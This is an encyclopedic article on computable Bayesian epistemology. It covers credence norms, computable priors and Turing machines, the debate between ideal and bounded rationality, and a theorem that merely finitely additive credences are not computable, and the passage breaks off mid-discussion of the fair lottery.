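# Computable Bayesian epistemology: norms of belief and learning for agents limited to what can be computed

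## Bayesian norms, idealised agents and what it means to compute a probability

Computable Bayesian epistemology is a research program in philosophy and mathematical logic about how agents with limited powers of reasoning ought to form and revise their beliefs. It builds on Bayesian epistemology, which represents beliefs by probabilities. Critics have long objected that no real reasoner could follow the Bayesian rules. Computable Bayesian epistemology keeps the probabilities but assumes that a computer program could do everything the agent does when it assigns or changes them. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Josiah Lopez-Wild (2024) asks whether such an agent can follow each Bayesian rule even in principle, and what weaker rule might replace any that it cannot follow.

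### The two core norms

Bayesians measure the strength of a belief by a number from 0 to 1, called a credence. Most of them accept two norms. Probabilism requires an agent's credences at any one time to obey the probability axioms: no credence is negative, the credences in all the possibilities together come to 1, and the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and B when A and B cannot both be true. Conditionalization requires an agent who learns A and nothing else to adopt its old credence in B given A as its new credence in B. The old credence in B given A is the old credence in "A and B" divided by the old credence in A, which must have been above 0.

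Suppose someone takes a coin from a drawer that holds one ordinary coin and one with heads on both sides, and cannot tell which it is. The first toss has three possible outcomes: ordinary coin and heads, ordinary coin and tails, and two-headed coin and heads. Credences of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 satisfy Probabilism, and they fix the credence in heads at 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. *Bayesian Epistemology*, Hanti Lin's 2022 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, breaks Conditionalization into steps that can be applied here. If the coin lands heads, the agent drops its credence in "ordinary coin and tails" to 0, then multiplies the other two credences by 1/0.75, or 4/3, so that they add to 1 again. Its credence is now 1/3 for the ordinary coin and 2/3 for the two-headed one. The agent is still twice as confident in "two-headed coin and heads" as in "ordinary coin and heads", because both outcomes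 include heads and so seeing heads gives no reason to change their ratio.

The best-known argument for Probabilism is based on betting. Lin gives the example of an agent with credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. If a credence of 0.75 makes $75 an acceptable price for a bet that pays $100, the agent will pay $75 to bet on the proposition and $30 to bet against it. Exactly one of the bets pays, so the agent spends $105 to collect $100 whether or not the proposition is true. Other Bayesians prefer to argue from accuracy. They hold that if an agent's credences break the probability axioms, the agent could have had other credences that are closer to the truth whatever the facts turn out to be.

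Neither norm determines which prior (the credences held before the evidence arrives) an agent should start with. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior that obeys the probability axioms, while objective Bayesians add further restrictions. *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* (Francesca Zaffora Blando, 2022) starts from this division. Computability also restricts priors, but for a different reason. An agent limited to what can be computed cannot have a prior that no program can compute, though such a prior might be as sensible as any other.

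### The complaint that nobody can comply

One version of the complaint concerns logic. A logical truth holds in every possibility, so the addition rule gives it the sum of all the credences, which is 1. A perfect Bayesian is therefore certain of every theorem, including those nobody has proved yet. Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience. Another version concerns precision. Lopez-Wild asks what reason anyone could have to put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% rather than 63.45%, and a real number can go on for infinitely many more digits. A third concerns updating. An agent may have credences in infinitely many propositions, and it must revise them all exactly after a single piece of evidence, even if it is unsure just what it has learned. Finally, psychologists and economists, including Daniel Kahneman, Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg, have documented biases that seem to show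 that people's beliefs break the probability axioms.

Lopez-Wild attributes all these worries to the bounded capacity of humans, other animals and AI systems to reason. This diagnosis is convincing for most of them. A finite reasoner cannot prove every theorem, store endless digits or recalculate infinitely many credences, and if it has to take short cuts, it will sometimes end up with incoherent beliefs. But bounded capacity only partly explains the worry about precision, so a theory of computational limits would not fully resolve it. A being with unlimited computing power might still find nothing in its evidence to favour 60% over 63.45%. Some Bayesians respond by letting credences be unsharp, bounded by an interval rather than having an exact value.

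The complaint gets its force from the principle that "ought" implies "can". Lin describes three replies. Some Bayesians remove the idealisations one at a time, as a physicist might first model a block on a frictionless plane and then add friction. Others say the norms describe an ideal and can be correct even if nobody can follow them. A third group thinks the idealisation is useful in itself, because a scientist who uses Bayesian software to make an inference does not want the software to imitate human limits.

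The computable approach belongs with the first reply. Cognitive scientists who model bounded reasoners often start from a computer with limited memory and time, and they can take the limits from experiments. Lopez-Wild drops those limits and requires only that some program could do the task. This position lies between the ideal epistemology that Jennifer Carr defends and the bounded rationality that David Thorstad defends. An agent with unlimited time and memory is still far from human, but such a weak requirement makes the negative results strong. If no program can satisfy a norm even with unlimited time, then neither can a person or a computer with less, provided that people cannot compute anything that programs cannot.

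### Machines and sequences

Logicians define exactly what a program can do by using the model of a computer that Alan Turing introduced in 1936. In the version Gordon Belot uses in *Mechanical Turkeys*, a Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding a 0 or a 1, and a processing unit that sits over one square at a time. The unit is always in one of finitely many internal states, and it follows a finite list of commands. Each command specifies, for a given state and the symbol being read, which symbol to write, whether to move one square left, move one square right or stay put, and which state to enter next. The machine stops when it enters one particular state.

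A machine can swap the 0s and 1s in a string with four commands. It starts on the blank square just left of the string, steps right and changes state. In the new state, it replaces each 0 with 1 and each 1 with 0, stepping right each time. It stops when it reaches a blank, with the swapped string on the tape to its left.

A function is computable if some Turing machine, given any input, stops after finitely many steps with the correct output on the tape. The inputs and outputs are strings of 0s and 1s, which can encode whole numbers, fractions or pairs of these. Some machines run for ever on certain inputs, and the functions they compute are undefined on those inputs.

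An infinite sequence of 0s and 1s is computable if some machine, given any number k, returns the kth bit. The alternating sequence 010101… is computable, and so are the binary digits of π. A counting argument shows that most sequences are not. Each machine is a finite list of commands, so one can number all the machines. The sequences cannot all be numbered. Given any numbered list of sequences, one can form a new sequence whose kth bit is the opposite of the kth bit of the kth sequence on the list. The new sequence differs from every sequence on the list, so the list was incomplete. The machines are therefore countable and the sequences uncountable, which means that most sequences have no machine that computes them.

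A machine can't flip the bits down the list, because it would first have to list programs for all the computable sequences and nothing else. Belot shows that no machine can do this. If one could, flipping the bits would yield a computable sequence missing from a list that was supposed to contain them all. A machine can easily list every program, but that list includes programs that never stop, and no mechanical procedure can weed all of them out.

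### Computable numbers

Credences are real numbers, and no machine can finish printing the digits of a number like π. Turing defined a notion of computable real number in the paper that introduced his machines, and the modern definition uses approximations. A real number r is computable if there is a single program that, given any whole number n, stops and returns a fraction qₙ with |r − qₙ| ≤ 2⁻ⁿ. The error is at most 1/1024 for n = 10 and less than a millionth for n = 20. All fractions are computable, as are π and e. Any other computable error bound that shrinks to zero would pick out the same numbers, but some such bound is needed because without one we couldn't tell how close a given approximation is to r.

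The counting argument also applies to credences. Every computable number has at least one program that computes it, and there are only countably many programs, but there are uncountably many real numbers between 0 and 1. Most of the values that a credence could in theory take are therefore uncomputable.

This helps with part of the worry about precision. An agent can have a credence with infinitely many digits without needing infinite memory, if it has a short program that produces the digits on request. But at any moment it has calculated only an approximation, and approximations alone cannot confirm that credences add to exactly 1. Suppose an agent's credences in three exclusive and exhaustive possibilities add to 1. However long the agent calculates, its results so far are also compatible with a total very slightly above 1. So an agent can satisfy Probabilism without being able to verify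 this by calculating its credences.

### Computable priors on data streams

Much of the literature concerns an agent who watches an endless series of yes-or-no observations, such as coin tosses. An infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, which philosophers call a data stream, represents the whole series. At each stage the agent has seen only a finite string. The set of all data streams that begin with a given string is a basic set. For example, the basic set for 01 contains every stream that starts with 0 and then 1.

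An agent may also have credences in events that no finite string settles, such as 1 turning up infinitely often, but it does not have to specify these credences separately. Let μ(σ) be the probability that the stream begins with the string σ. The empty string must get 1, since every stream begins with it, and each σ must satisfy μ(σ) = μ(σ0) + μ(σ1), since the bit after σ is either 0 or 1. Zaffora Blando appeals to Carathéodory's extension theorem, by which any assignment that meets these two conditions extends to exactly one probability measure on the Borel events. These are the events built from basic sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions, and they include practically any event that comes up in statistics.

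A prior μ is computable if a single program, given any string σ and number n, returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of μ(σ). Having a single program lets the agent compute each credence when it needs it. If each value had its own program, with nothing to connect them, the agent would have to store infinitely many programs. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, use the same definition and also assume that every basic set has positive probability, so the agent never observes a finite string to which it had given credence 0.

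The method does not work for every event. One exception, with the Turing machines numbered from 0, is the event that the stream begins with k 0s and then a 1, for some k such that machine k eventually stops when started on a blank tape. On tosses of a fair coin, k 0s followed by a 1 have probability 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, so the (k+1)th binary digit of the event's probability is 1 if machine k stops and 0 if it does not. No program can decide for every machine whether it stops, so no program can approximate this probability to every requested precision. The fair-coin prior is still computable, so a computable prior can commit an agent to credences it cannot compute.

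Bernoulli measures, which describe a coin with a fixed bias, are the standard example of a prior on data streams. If each bit is 0 with probability r, independently of the rest, a string with k 0s and m 1s has probability rᵏ(1 − r)ᵐ. With r = 1/3, the string 001 has probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/27. Belot notes that the measure is computable exactly when r is. Given a program for r, one can compute the probability of any string by multiplying sufficiently accurate approximations. Given a program for the measure, one can compute r as the probability of the string 0. Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not computable, so a computable agent cannot build most biases into its prior exactly. Over any fixed number of tosses, a fraction close enough to r gives almost the same probabilities. Over an infinite stream, however, the two priors disagree completely, because by the law of large numbers each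 assigns probability 1 to the proportion of 0s tending to its own bias.

A measure can also put all its weight on a single data stream S. Strings that begin S get probability 1 and all others get 0, which is the prior of an agent who is sure of every observation in advance. This measure is computable exactly when S is. We can use a program for S to compute the measure by checking whether a string matches the beginning of S. Conversely, a program for the measure lets us recover S bit by bit, by checking at each step whether adding a 0 or a 1 gives a string of probability 1. Approximating the probability to within 1/4 is enough to tell.

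A computable agent can also divide its credence between hypotheses. One of Zaffora Blando's examples is a prior with weight 1/4 on a fair coin and weight 3/4 on the coin with r = 1/3. The credence that the first bit is 0 is then 1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 3/8, and the credence that the first two bits are both 0 is 1/4 × 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/9 = 7/48. After the agent sees a 0, Conditionalization sets its credence in a second 0 at 7/48 divided by 3/8, or 7/18. This is slightly more than 3/8 because the observation moved some weight towards the fair coin. The calculation uses only arithmetic on computable numbers, as does any update on a finite string of positive probability.

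Belot describes a prior for an agent who thinks the data follow one of infinitely many definite patterns. The first pattern gets probability 9/10, the second 9/100, the third 9/1000 and so on. If one machine can generate all the patterns, this prior is computable too. The patterns after the mth have a combined probability of only 1/10ᵐ, so a program can ignore them once m is large enough for the accuracy the agent wants.

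### The same probability theory, in part

Hilary Putnam opened the study of what computable learners can predict in 1963, before the program had its name. Tom Sterkenburg has since discussed and extended Putnam's approach, and Belot has applied the theory that developed from it to Bayesians. Simon Huttegger, Sean Walsh and Zaffora Blando work mainly on long-run learning. In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (2025), they argue that computable probability theory is a suitable framework for more realistic Bayesian reasoners. Lopez-Wild has written on the additivity of credences and on how an agent might arrive at a computable prior.

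None of them proposes new mathematics. A computable number is an ordinary real number and a computable prior is an ordinary probability measure, so the theorems of probability theory still apply to them. "We are not changing probability theory," Lopez-Wild writes; the aim is to identify the part of it that a program can carry out. Theorems restricted to computable objects can also be stronger, because more is true of every member of a smaller class. According to Lopez-Wild, most of the measures that statisticians and formal epistemologists use in practice are already computable. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2024) makes a similar observation. This is plausible for priors used in practice, whose parameters are usually simple fractions or familiar constants. It does not yet answer the critics,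 because some Bayesian norm might still require an agent with a computable prior to take a step that no program can perform.

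## The dispute over ideal and bounded rationality, and the middle position

Suppose someone proves that no program can satisfy a certain Bayesian norm. Lopez-Wild would conclude that the norm does not bind real agents. Another philosopher could accept the proof but reply that the norm binds everyone, even though everyone falls short of it. The choice between these responses depends on whether a mind's limits affect what it is rational for that mind to believe. Jennifer Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, argues that at the most fundamental level they do not. David Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, argues that they do, partly in reply to Carr.

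### How an unreachable norm could apply to people

Ideal epistemologists ask what a perfectly rational believer with unlimited computing power would believe, and they often endorse norms such as logical omniscience, Probabilism and Conditionalization. Non-ideal epistemologists, who include theorists of bounded rationality, look for norms that most people can satisfy much of the time. Carr holds that the ideal norms apply to actual people, who fail to satisfy them. This view faces three objections. First, ordinary speakers call many people rational, so a philosopher who says that nobody is rational seems to mean something else by the word. Second, if "ought" implies "can", people are not bound by norms they cannot satisfy. Third, if everyone is always irrational, it seems pointless to study norms that do not distinguish a conscientious judge of evidence from a conspiracy theorist.

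Her answer comes from linguistics. On a standard account by Angelika Kratzer, the word "ought" depends on a ranking of possibilities from better to worse and on a set of circumstances that the speaker treats as fixed. A person ought to do something if she does it in all the best possibilities that those circumstances leave open. Suppose Kerry's library books are due by 6 p.m. She ought to return them by then. But if she is still an hour away at 5:40, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. These claims are compatible because they use the same ranking, the library's, with different fixed circumstances. The second holds Kerry's lateness fixed, which rules out returning the books on time and makes returning them tomorrow the best remaining possibility.

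Carr thinks that ideal and non-ideal epistemologists rank states of belief in the same order, and differ only in whether they treat cognitive limits as fixed when they say what a person ought to believe. A person ought to update by Conditionalization, and so never lose evidence. But if she has forgotten something, she ought to have credences that fit the evidence she still remembers. On this account, both kinds of epistemologist study the same subject, and people who fall short of the ideal can still do better or worse.

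In the ideal sense of "ought", "can" excludes very little, perhaps only what is metaphysically impossible. Carr argues that no acceptable norm requires certainty of every truth, including truths for which one has no evidence, although this broad sense of "can" might seem to make such certainty a requirement of ideal rationality. Suppose p is true and you are uncertain of it. A norm of believing all actual truths would require you to believe both p and that you are uncertain of p. Believing both would make the second belief false, so you would break the norm by trying to follow it.

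### Carr's charges against non-ideal theories

Carr argues that the verdicts of non-ideal epistemology are not "normatively robust", meaning that they are conventional, seriously context-sensitive or both, though she does not want philosophers to give it up. She defines a convention as a regularity in behaviour that helps people coordinate, where another regularity would have worked just as well if most people had adopted it. Driving on the left is an example. A type of evaluation is seriously context-sensitive if it depends on a parameter that has no normatively correct setting. Dependence on context is harmless if there is a correct setting. For example, people with different moral theories may use "morally ought" differently, but if exactly one moral theory is true, it can supply the correct setting.

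The argument about convention starts from the view, defended by Sinan Dogramaci and others, that people call each other rational or irrational to encourage reliable reasoning, so that they can trust what others tell them. Trust works best when everyone reasons by the same rules, but sometimes no single set of rules is best for reaching true beliefs. One person might need to see 23 quokkas with black noses, and none without, to become 80% confident that all quokkas have black noses, while another needs only 19. If neither rule is a better guide to the truth, a community that wants a single rule has to pick one arbitrarily.

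Limited minds must make further arbitrary choices. Nobody can adopt all of the infinitely many valid rules of deduction, so a community settles on a small stock, and many different stocks would do equally well. Carr gives the example of a fictional Lagrange, who passes directly from the axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares. The inference is valid, but non-ideal epistemologists generally dismiss it as a lucky guess. Limits can therefore lead a community to forbid an inference that an ideal reasoner is free to make, as well as excuse people from demanding norms.

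Carr recognises that many readers will not accept this picture of evaluation, but her argument about context does not rely on it. That argument concerns which limits a theorist should treat as fixed. Non-ideal epistemologists relax the requirements of rationality to allow for some limits, including those on computing power, storage, processing speed and memory. But they still count implicit bias, unreliable heuristics, delusional reasoning and overestimating one's own driving ability as failures of rationality, although these too are limitations of human minds.

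Carr objects to two ways of justifying the division between limits that lower the bar for rationality and biases that do not. Many biases are as widespread as limits on memory, so the division cannot rest on the limits being universal and biases varying from culture to culture. And if Fictional Lagrange were real, the limits would no longer be universal, but the rest of us would hardly be irrational for our ignorance of mathematics. The division also cannot rest on people being able to reduce their biases but not improve their memory or speed, because people can train their memories and practise deduction. Carr concludes that theorists could have drawn the line elsewhere, and that convention or context decides where it falls.

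Carr adds that non-ideal epistemologists make no allowance for differences between individuals. On their view, a conspiracy theorist is not excused for being unusually prone to conspiracy theories. In ethics, by contrast, Jeff Bezos may have a duty to give $123 billion to charity, but other people do not, because they cannot. Carr thinks that if there were a normatively correct sense of "can" for epistemology, it would also vary with individual ability. She admits that this is a bare intuition.

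### Thorstad's appeal to cognitive architecture

Thorstad begins with action, where philosophers universally accept that a person's limits affect what they ought to do. Nobody can have a duty to lift a five-ton boulder. Time and effort matter too, since a person who is able to walk from Oxford to London may still be irrational not to take the train. Thorstad thinks that ability, time and effort matter to thought in the same way. He leans towards the view that bounded rationality is the only kind of rationality, but leaves open whether ideal rationality is a separate kind of assessment.

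He replies to the charge of conventionalism that a bounded theory need not adopt Dogramaci's view of evaluation. A theorist could start from the standard that agents should make their beliefs as accurate or as coherent as possible, and then ask what a given limited agent should do to meet it, without appealing to agreement within a community. The reply succeeds against much of Carr's argument, because the arbitrary choices she describes arise only if everyone has to follow the same rules. If two methods are equally accurate for an agent, an accuracy standard can permit both.

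Thorstad answers the charge of serious context-sensitivity with a distinction from cognitive science between an agent's cognitive architecture, which stays constant over time and across tasks, and the features of her mind that vary. The capacity of working memory belongs to the architecture, for example, but the beliefs in working memory at the moment do not. He proposes that we treat all the facts about an agent's own architecture as fixed, and nothing else about how her mind works. He defends "ought implies can", the principle that rationality cannot require an agent to carry out a procedure beyond her ability, on the same basis. She cannot change her architecture at the moment of choice, so we should ask what she ought to do with the one she has.

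The proposal divides Carr's examples roughly as ordinary judgement does. Computing power, storage and processing speed are features of the architecture. Unreliable heuristics and delusional reasoning are processes, and the same architecture could run better ones. An inflated opinion of one's driving results from a poor process. Memory's limited capacity is architectural, but forgetting a partner's birthday is not. Thorstad leaves implicit bias partly open, because philosophers disagree about whether such biases are irrational, or even blameworthy.

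Thorstad's treatment of delusion is less secure. Carr regards somatoparaphrenia as a clear case of irrationality. People with this condition believe that one of their own limbs belongs to someone else, and they invent elaborate explanations when shown proof to the contrary. Thorstad holds people responsible for delusional reasoning because their architecture allows them to reason in other ways, but this may not be true of someone with a brain lesion. He could answer that the delusion concerns a single topic, and that only limits that apply across topics are architectural. But a person may have no more control over a lesion than over the size of her working memory, so he would still need to explain why only general limits count as excuses.

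Thorstad concedes that he may not be able to draw "a perfectly bright line" between the limits that matter and those that do not. He compares this distinction to the one between culpable and non-culpable ignorance, which most philosophers accept even though many are unsure where to draw it. The comparison is fair, because a boundary can be blurred without being a matter of convention.

Thorstad recommends building human limits into Bayesian norms, and does not think these limits put the norms out of reach. His example comes from cognitive science. Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that a distant tree is a pine and 30% likely that it is a birch. To be right as often as possible, one should always answer "pine". But psychologists have repeatedly found that people tend to match their answers to the probabilities, so they would say "pine" only about 70% of the time. We would expect this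 if people answered by drawing a single sample from memory. When time is short or thinking takes a lot of effort, it may be rational to draw only one sample. Someone with more time should draw more samples, and would then say "pine" more often.

On this view, what is rational for an agent varies with her abilities and the time and effort it takes to use them. Thorstad accepts this, writing that the capacity to think for longer can make it rational to do so, just as more money may allow a person to buy champagne instead of water. He goes further in *Inquiry under bounds*, where he says that a strategy is rational only relative to an environment and that we should never ask whether it is rational without specifying the environment.

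Lopez-Wild considers this the main weakness of bounded rationality. Whether an agent's beliefs should satisfy Probabilism has no single answer under the theory, because it depends on the agent's abilities. Lopez-Wild suspects that ideal epistemologists want to avoid this sort of context-sensitivity. But it is not the defect that Carr describes. A rule such as "give what you can afford" requires different sums from different people, but the rule itself is definite. Carr herself expects a normatively correct "can" to vary with ability. Thorstad's theory does lack generality, because it needs a separate answer for each kind of mind.

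### One bound for everyone

Lopez-Wild (preprint 2024, published in *Philosophy of Science* in 2026) proposes a single bound for all agents, the Turing machine. The theory ignores limits on time and memory, as well as noise, the random errors that affect any physical system. Applying it therefore doesn't require sorting human limits or knowing facts about the particular agent. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) count the work of Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando as part of the same project, and treat computability as the gold standard for probabilities that people can use in reasoning.

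The argument from computability to norms has five steps.

1. Real agents cannot do anything, in forming or revising credences, that a Turing machine with unlimited time and memory could not do.
2. A theorem shows that no Turing machine can satisfy a certain norm.
3. So no real agent can satisfy that norm.
4. If agents ought to satisfy a norm, then they can satisfy it.
5. So it is not the case that real agents ought to satisfy that norm.

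Only step 2 is mathematics. Step 1 is a claim about real agents, and step 4 is a principle about norms. Lopez-Wild's contribution to step 2 is a theorem that no program can compute merely finitely additive credences, which add correctly over finitely many exclusive events but not over every infinite list of them.

Step 3 also may not follow from step 2. A theorem may show only that no single program can handle all of the infinitely many cases a norm covers, and an agent could still comply in every case it meets. Conditionalization might be an example, if a program that cannot update on every possible piece of evidence can still update on the evidence it receives. The argument would then show only that real agents have no duty to be able to comply in every case.

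### "Not required" and "required not to"

Lopez-Wild writes that computable agents "ought not" to do what they cannot do. A footnote clarifies that this means they have no duty to do it, not that they have a duty to refrain. If O(N) stands for "the agent ought to satisfy N", the conclusion is ¬O(N) rather than O(¬N).

If nobody can satisfy a norm N, "ought implies can" entails only that N is not obligatory, ¬O(N), and not that satisfying N is forbidden, O(¬N). *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2026) compares ten versions of the principle, whose basic idea is "what the agent can't do, the agent is not obliged to do". It gives the example of someone tied to a chair who cannot open the window. The principle frees her from any duty to open it, but does not give her a duty to keep it shut. One of the ten versions says that a duty exists only if it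 can be violated. Nobody could violate a ban on satisfying N, so this version rules out such a ban.

The ten versions also differ in what they mean by "can". On one version, a duty requires only that the outcome could come about, while on a stronger one, the agent must be able to bring it about by choice. An eclipse of the moon is possible, for example, but no one can choose to cause one. Lopez-Wild's argument needs only the weaker version, because if step 1 is true, a real agent's credences could not satisfy an uncomputable norm, by choice or otherwise. This is an advantage in epistemology, where many philosophers doubt that people can choose their beliefs.

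The argument does not settle whether an agent with no duty to satisfy a norm still has a duty to come as close as it can. Carr points out that the next best state of belief need not be the one nearest to the ideal. For example, fictional Lagrange gains a true belief by his leap, and so moves closer to logical omniscience, but by ordinary standards he would have done better not to make the leap.

### What Lopez-Wild claims for the position

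Lopez-Wild claims that the results apply to any agent no more powerful than a Turing machine, and gives as examples the author, the reader, a computer and the author's dog. But only the negative results are this general. If some machine can satisfy a norm, it doesn't follow that a person can.

The theory also does not vary with context, since it uses the same model of computation for every agent. Lopez-Wild argues that the choice of model is not a mere convention, because the Turing machine is the paradigm mathematical model of computation. The history of computable analysis, the mathematics that the program relies on, provides some support for this, since different schools defined its central concepts differently and their definitions turned out to be either equivalent or inadequate for their purpose. This shows that the boundary of the computable is not arbitrary, but Carr would still want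 to know whether norms of belief should use this boundary or a tighter one.

Finally, Lopez-Wild claims to recover a version of "ought implies can". This version is weak because it allows norms that would take a machine longer than any human life to satisfy.

### What each side could accept

Carr could accept steps 1 to 3 without changing her view. She would reject step 4 for the ideal "ought", but she could accept the conclusion as a non-ideal claim that treats computability as one of the fixed circumstances. She would then still rank the uncomputable norm highest, with the computable one as a fallback, like the rule about paying library fines. Step 4 is a claim about norms, so no theorem about computability could show that she is wrong to reject it.

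Lopez-Wild objects that ideal epistemologists must call all humans irrational, and so cannot distinguish a careful planner from someone who plans by horoscopes. Carr's ranking allows the distinction, though on her view convention partly determines the order below the top. Computable Bayesians may not be able to do better, because the planner and the horoscope reader probably both have credences that break the probability axioms. If so, both violate Probabilism even after we restrict it to computable credences.

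Thorstad could accept all five steps, since whatever is beyond every Turing machine is also beyond every human architecture. Lopez-Wild presents the program as an addition to bounded rationality that shows some tasks are impossible whatever an individual's limits. But Thorstad would deny that a norm binds people merely because some machine could satisfy it. He would also want to know which method of thinking a person should use and how much effort to put into it, which can't be worked out from a theory that ignores time and memory.

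Philosophers are still debating Carr's defence of the ideal. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), a reply to Carr, argues that idealised epistemology cannot establish robust norms by itself, because philosophers need to confirm that its central results also hold in other contexts. Computable Bayesians could carry out one such check by testing whether a norm defended for unlimited agents still holds when credences must be computable. A philosopher who works on ideal epistemology and rejects step 4 would still have a reason to care about the result, since a norm that fails the check may owe its appeal to the idealisation.

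## Additivity: can a computable agent believe in a fair lottery on the natural numbers?

An agent can apply the addition rule in Probabilism repeatedly to add up its credences in any finite number of exclusive possibilities. This is called finite additivity. Standard probability theory also requires countable additivity, which extends this to infinite lists. If no two of the events A₁, A₂, A₃, … can occur together, the credence that one of them occurs must equal the infinite sum P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …. A probability that is finitely but not countably additive is called merely finitely additive.

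Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of subjective Bayesianism, objected to the stronger rule with the example of a lottery that has one ticket for each natural number, where every ticket has the same chance of winning. If an agent's credence in each ticket were above 0, the credences in a large enough finite set of tickets would sum to more than 1, which breaks even finite additivity. So the credence in each ticket must be 0. Every finite set of tickets then gets credence 0, and every cofinite set, meaning one that leaves out only finitely many tickets, gets credence 1. These values obey finite additivity but break countable additivity, because the credences in the individual tickets sum to 0 while the credence that some ticket wins is 1.

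A countably additive agent therefore has to favour some tickets over others. It might give the first ticket 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. Whatever series it chooses, it will give more than 99% of its credence to some finite set of tickets, although infinitely many remain. De Finetti thought a theory of credence should allow people to consider the tickets equally likely, so he rejected countable additivity as a requirement.

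The betting argument for Probabilism seems to count against de Finetti. An agent with his credences should be willing to sell, for nothing, a bet on each ticket that pays £1 if that ticket wins. One ticket must win, so an agent who sells all these bets is certain to lose £1. Howson (2024), in *Beyond Finite Additivity*, explains that de Finetti avoided this result by defining credences as coherent if no finite set of bets guarantees a loss. In the lottery, a guaranteed loss requires a bet on every one of the infinitely many tickets.

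### What the lottery leaves open

Calling the lottery fair does not fix a credence for every set of tickets. The natural credence that an even number wins is 1/2, because the proportion of even numbers among the first n numbers tends to 1/2 as n grows. Mathematicians call this limit the natural density of the set. Some sets have no natural density, such as the set of numbers that begin with the digit 1. These make up exactly 1/9 of the numbers from 1 to 99, about 56% of those from 1 to 199, and 1/9 again of those from 1 to 999, and the proportion keeps rising and falling like this forever. *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* (2014) describes three ways of making "uniform" precise, due to Oliver Schirokauer and Joseph Kadane, and notes that even the strictest does not determine a unique probability for sets without a natural density.

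An agent could try to fill in the missing values one by one, but nobody can write down a rule that does this for all sets. Lauwers (2010), in *Purely finitely additive measures are non-constructible objects*, proved that without the axiom of choice, the usual axioms of set theory do not imply that such a probability exists. The axiom of choice allows infinitely many selections at once without a rule for making them.

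De Finetti's own coherence theorem is also nonconstructive. It implies that if an agent's prices for some bets are coherent, then a finitely additive probability on all events agrees with them. Lopez-Wild cites a proof by Michael Nielsen that this theorem is equivalent to the Hahn–Banach theorem, which concerns extending a function from part of a space to the whole. The Hahn–Banach theorem is weaker than the axiom of choice, but it too guarantees that an extension exists without showing how to construct one. Lopez-Wild takes this as a reason to suspect that merely finitely additive probabilities are poor models of limited agents. The reason is not conclusive, because the difficulty lies in extending credences to every event, which a limited agent may not need to do.

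### Machines that read and write for ever

There are uncountably many sets of natural numbers, so finite strings cannot name them all. To ask whether a program can compute the credence in an arbitrary set, we need machines that accept infinite inputs. Computable analysis uses type-2 machines, which are Turing machines with infinite input tapes, working tapes and an output tape. The machine reads its input from left to right, calculates on the working tapes, and writes its output one symbol at a time. It may run forever, but it cannot erase its output. Otherwise, no part of the output would be reliable at any finite time, because the machine might replace it later.

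A representation uses infinite strings as names for objects. For example, a name for a real number r can be any sequence of fractions whose nth member is within 2⁻ⁿ of r. A function f is computable, relative to a choice of names, if some machine turns every name of an object x into a name of f(x).

What a machine can compute with real numbers depends on how we name them. Suppose we named them by their decimal digits and wanted a machine to multiply by 3. Given the input 0.333…, the machine must write the first digit of its answer after reading only finitely many 3s. If the next input digit is a 2, the answer is below 1 and must start with 0, but if it is a 4, the answer is above 1 and must start with 1. Either choice is wrong for some input, so no machine can triple every real number in decimal notation. If the names are sequences of fractions, the machine can triple each fraction, starting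 two places further along the sequence to keep the error small enough.

To avoid such accidents, computable analysts use admissible representations. These depend on a topology, which specifies the open sets of objects. Open sets are roughly the properties that a good enough approximation can confirm. An object's standard name lists the basic open sets that contain it, which for a real number could be intervals between two fractions. Lopez-Wild calls a representation admissible if machines can translate its names into standard names and back. *Effective bases and notions of effective second countability in computable analysis* (2025) uses a more general definition, which requires the translations to be continuous but not necessarily computable.

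With admissible names, every computable function is continuous, a theorem that *How incomputable is the separable Hahn-Banach theorem?* (2008) credits to Christoph Kreitz and Klaus Weihrauch. A machine has to write each part of its answer after reading finitely many symbols, so any other input that starts with the same symbols gets the same partial answer. Close inputs must therefore have close outputs, and a function that jumps cannot be computable. For example, no machine can take a real number and return 1 if it is exactly 0 and 0 otherwise. If the fractions it reads are 0, 0, 0 and so on, it must return 1 after finitely many of them, but some tiny positive number has a name that begins with the same fractions, and the machine would wrongly return 1 for that number too.

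### Lopez-Wild's theorem

Countable additivity is also a form of continuity. Take mutually exclusive events B₁, B₂, B₃, … and let Aₙ be the event that one of the first n occurs. The events Aₙ grow towards the event A that any of them occurs. By finite additivity, P(Aₙ) is the sum of the first n credences. Countable additivity therefore holds exactly when, for every such sequence, P(Aₙ) tends to P(A) as n grows. In the lottery, the sets {1, …, n} grow towards the set of all natural numbers, but each has credence 0 while the whole set has credence 1.

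Lopez-Wild uses the two facts to prove that no merely finitely additive probability on a countably generated algebra is computable. An algebra is a family of events closed under "not", "and" and "or", and it is countably generated if one can build it from countably many events. The proof starts from the fact that a computable probability P is continuous. If the events Aₙ grow towards A, they converge to A in the topology on events, so the credences P(Aₙ) converge to P(A). P is therefore countably additive.

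No machine can compute the credences for a fair lottery if it is given each set of tickets as a membership list. Let the name of a set be an infinite string whose nth symbol is 1 if ticket n belongs to the set and 0 if it does not. The set of all tickets has the name 1111… and credence 1, so on this input the machine must eventually write a fraction within 1/4 of 1. Suppose it has read m symbols by then, all of them 1s. Given the set {1, …, m}, whose name is m 1s followed by 0s forever, the machine reads the same m symbols and writes the same fraction, but the correct credence is 0. A machine that reads more symbols before writing its answer fails in the same way on a larger finite set.

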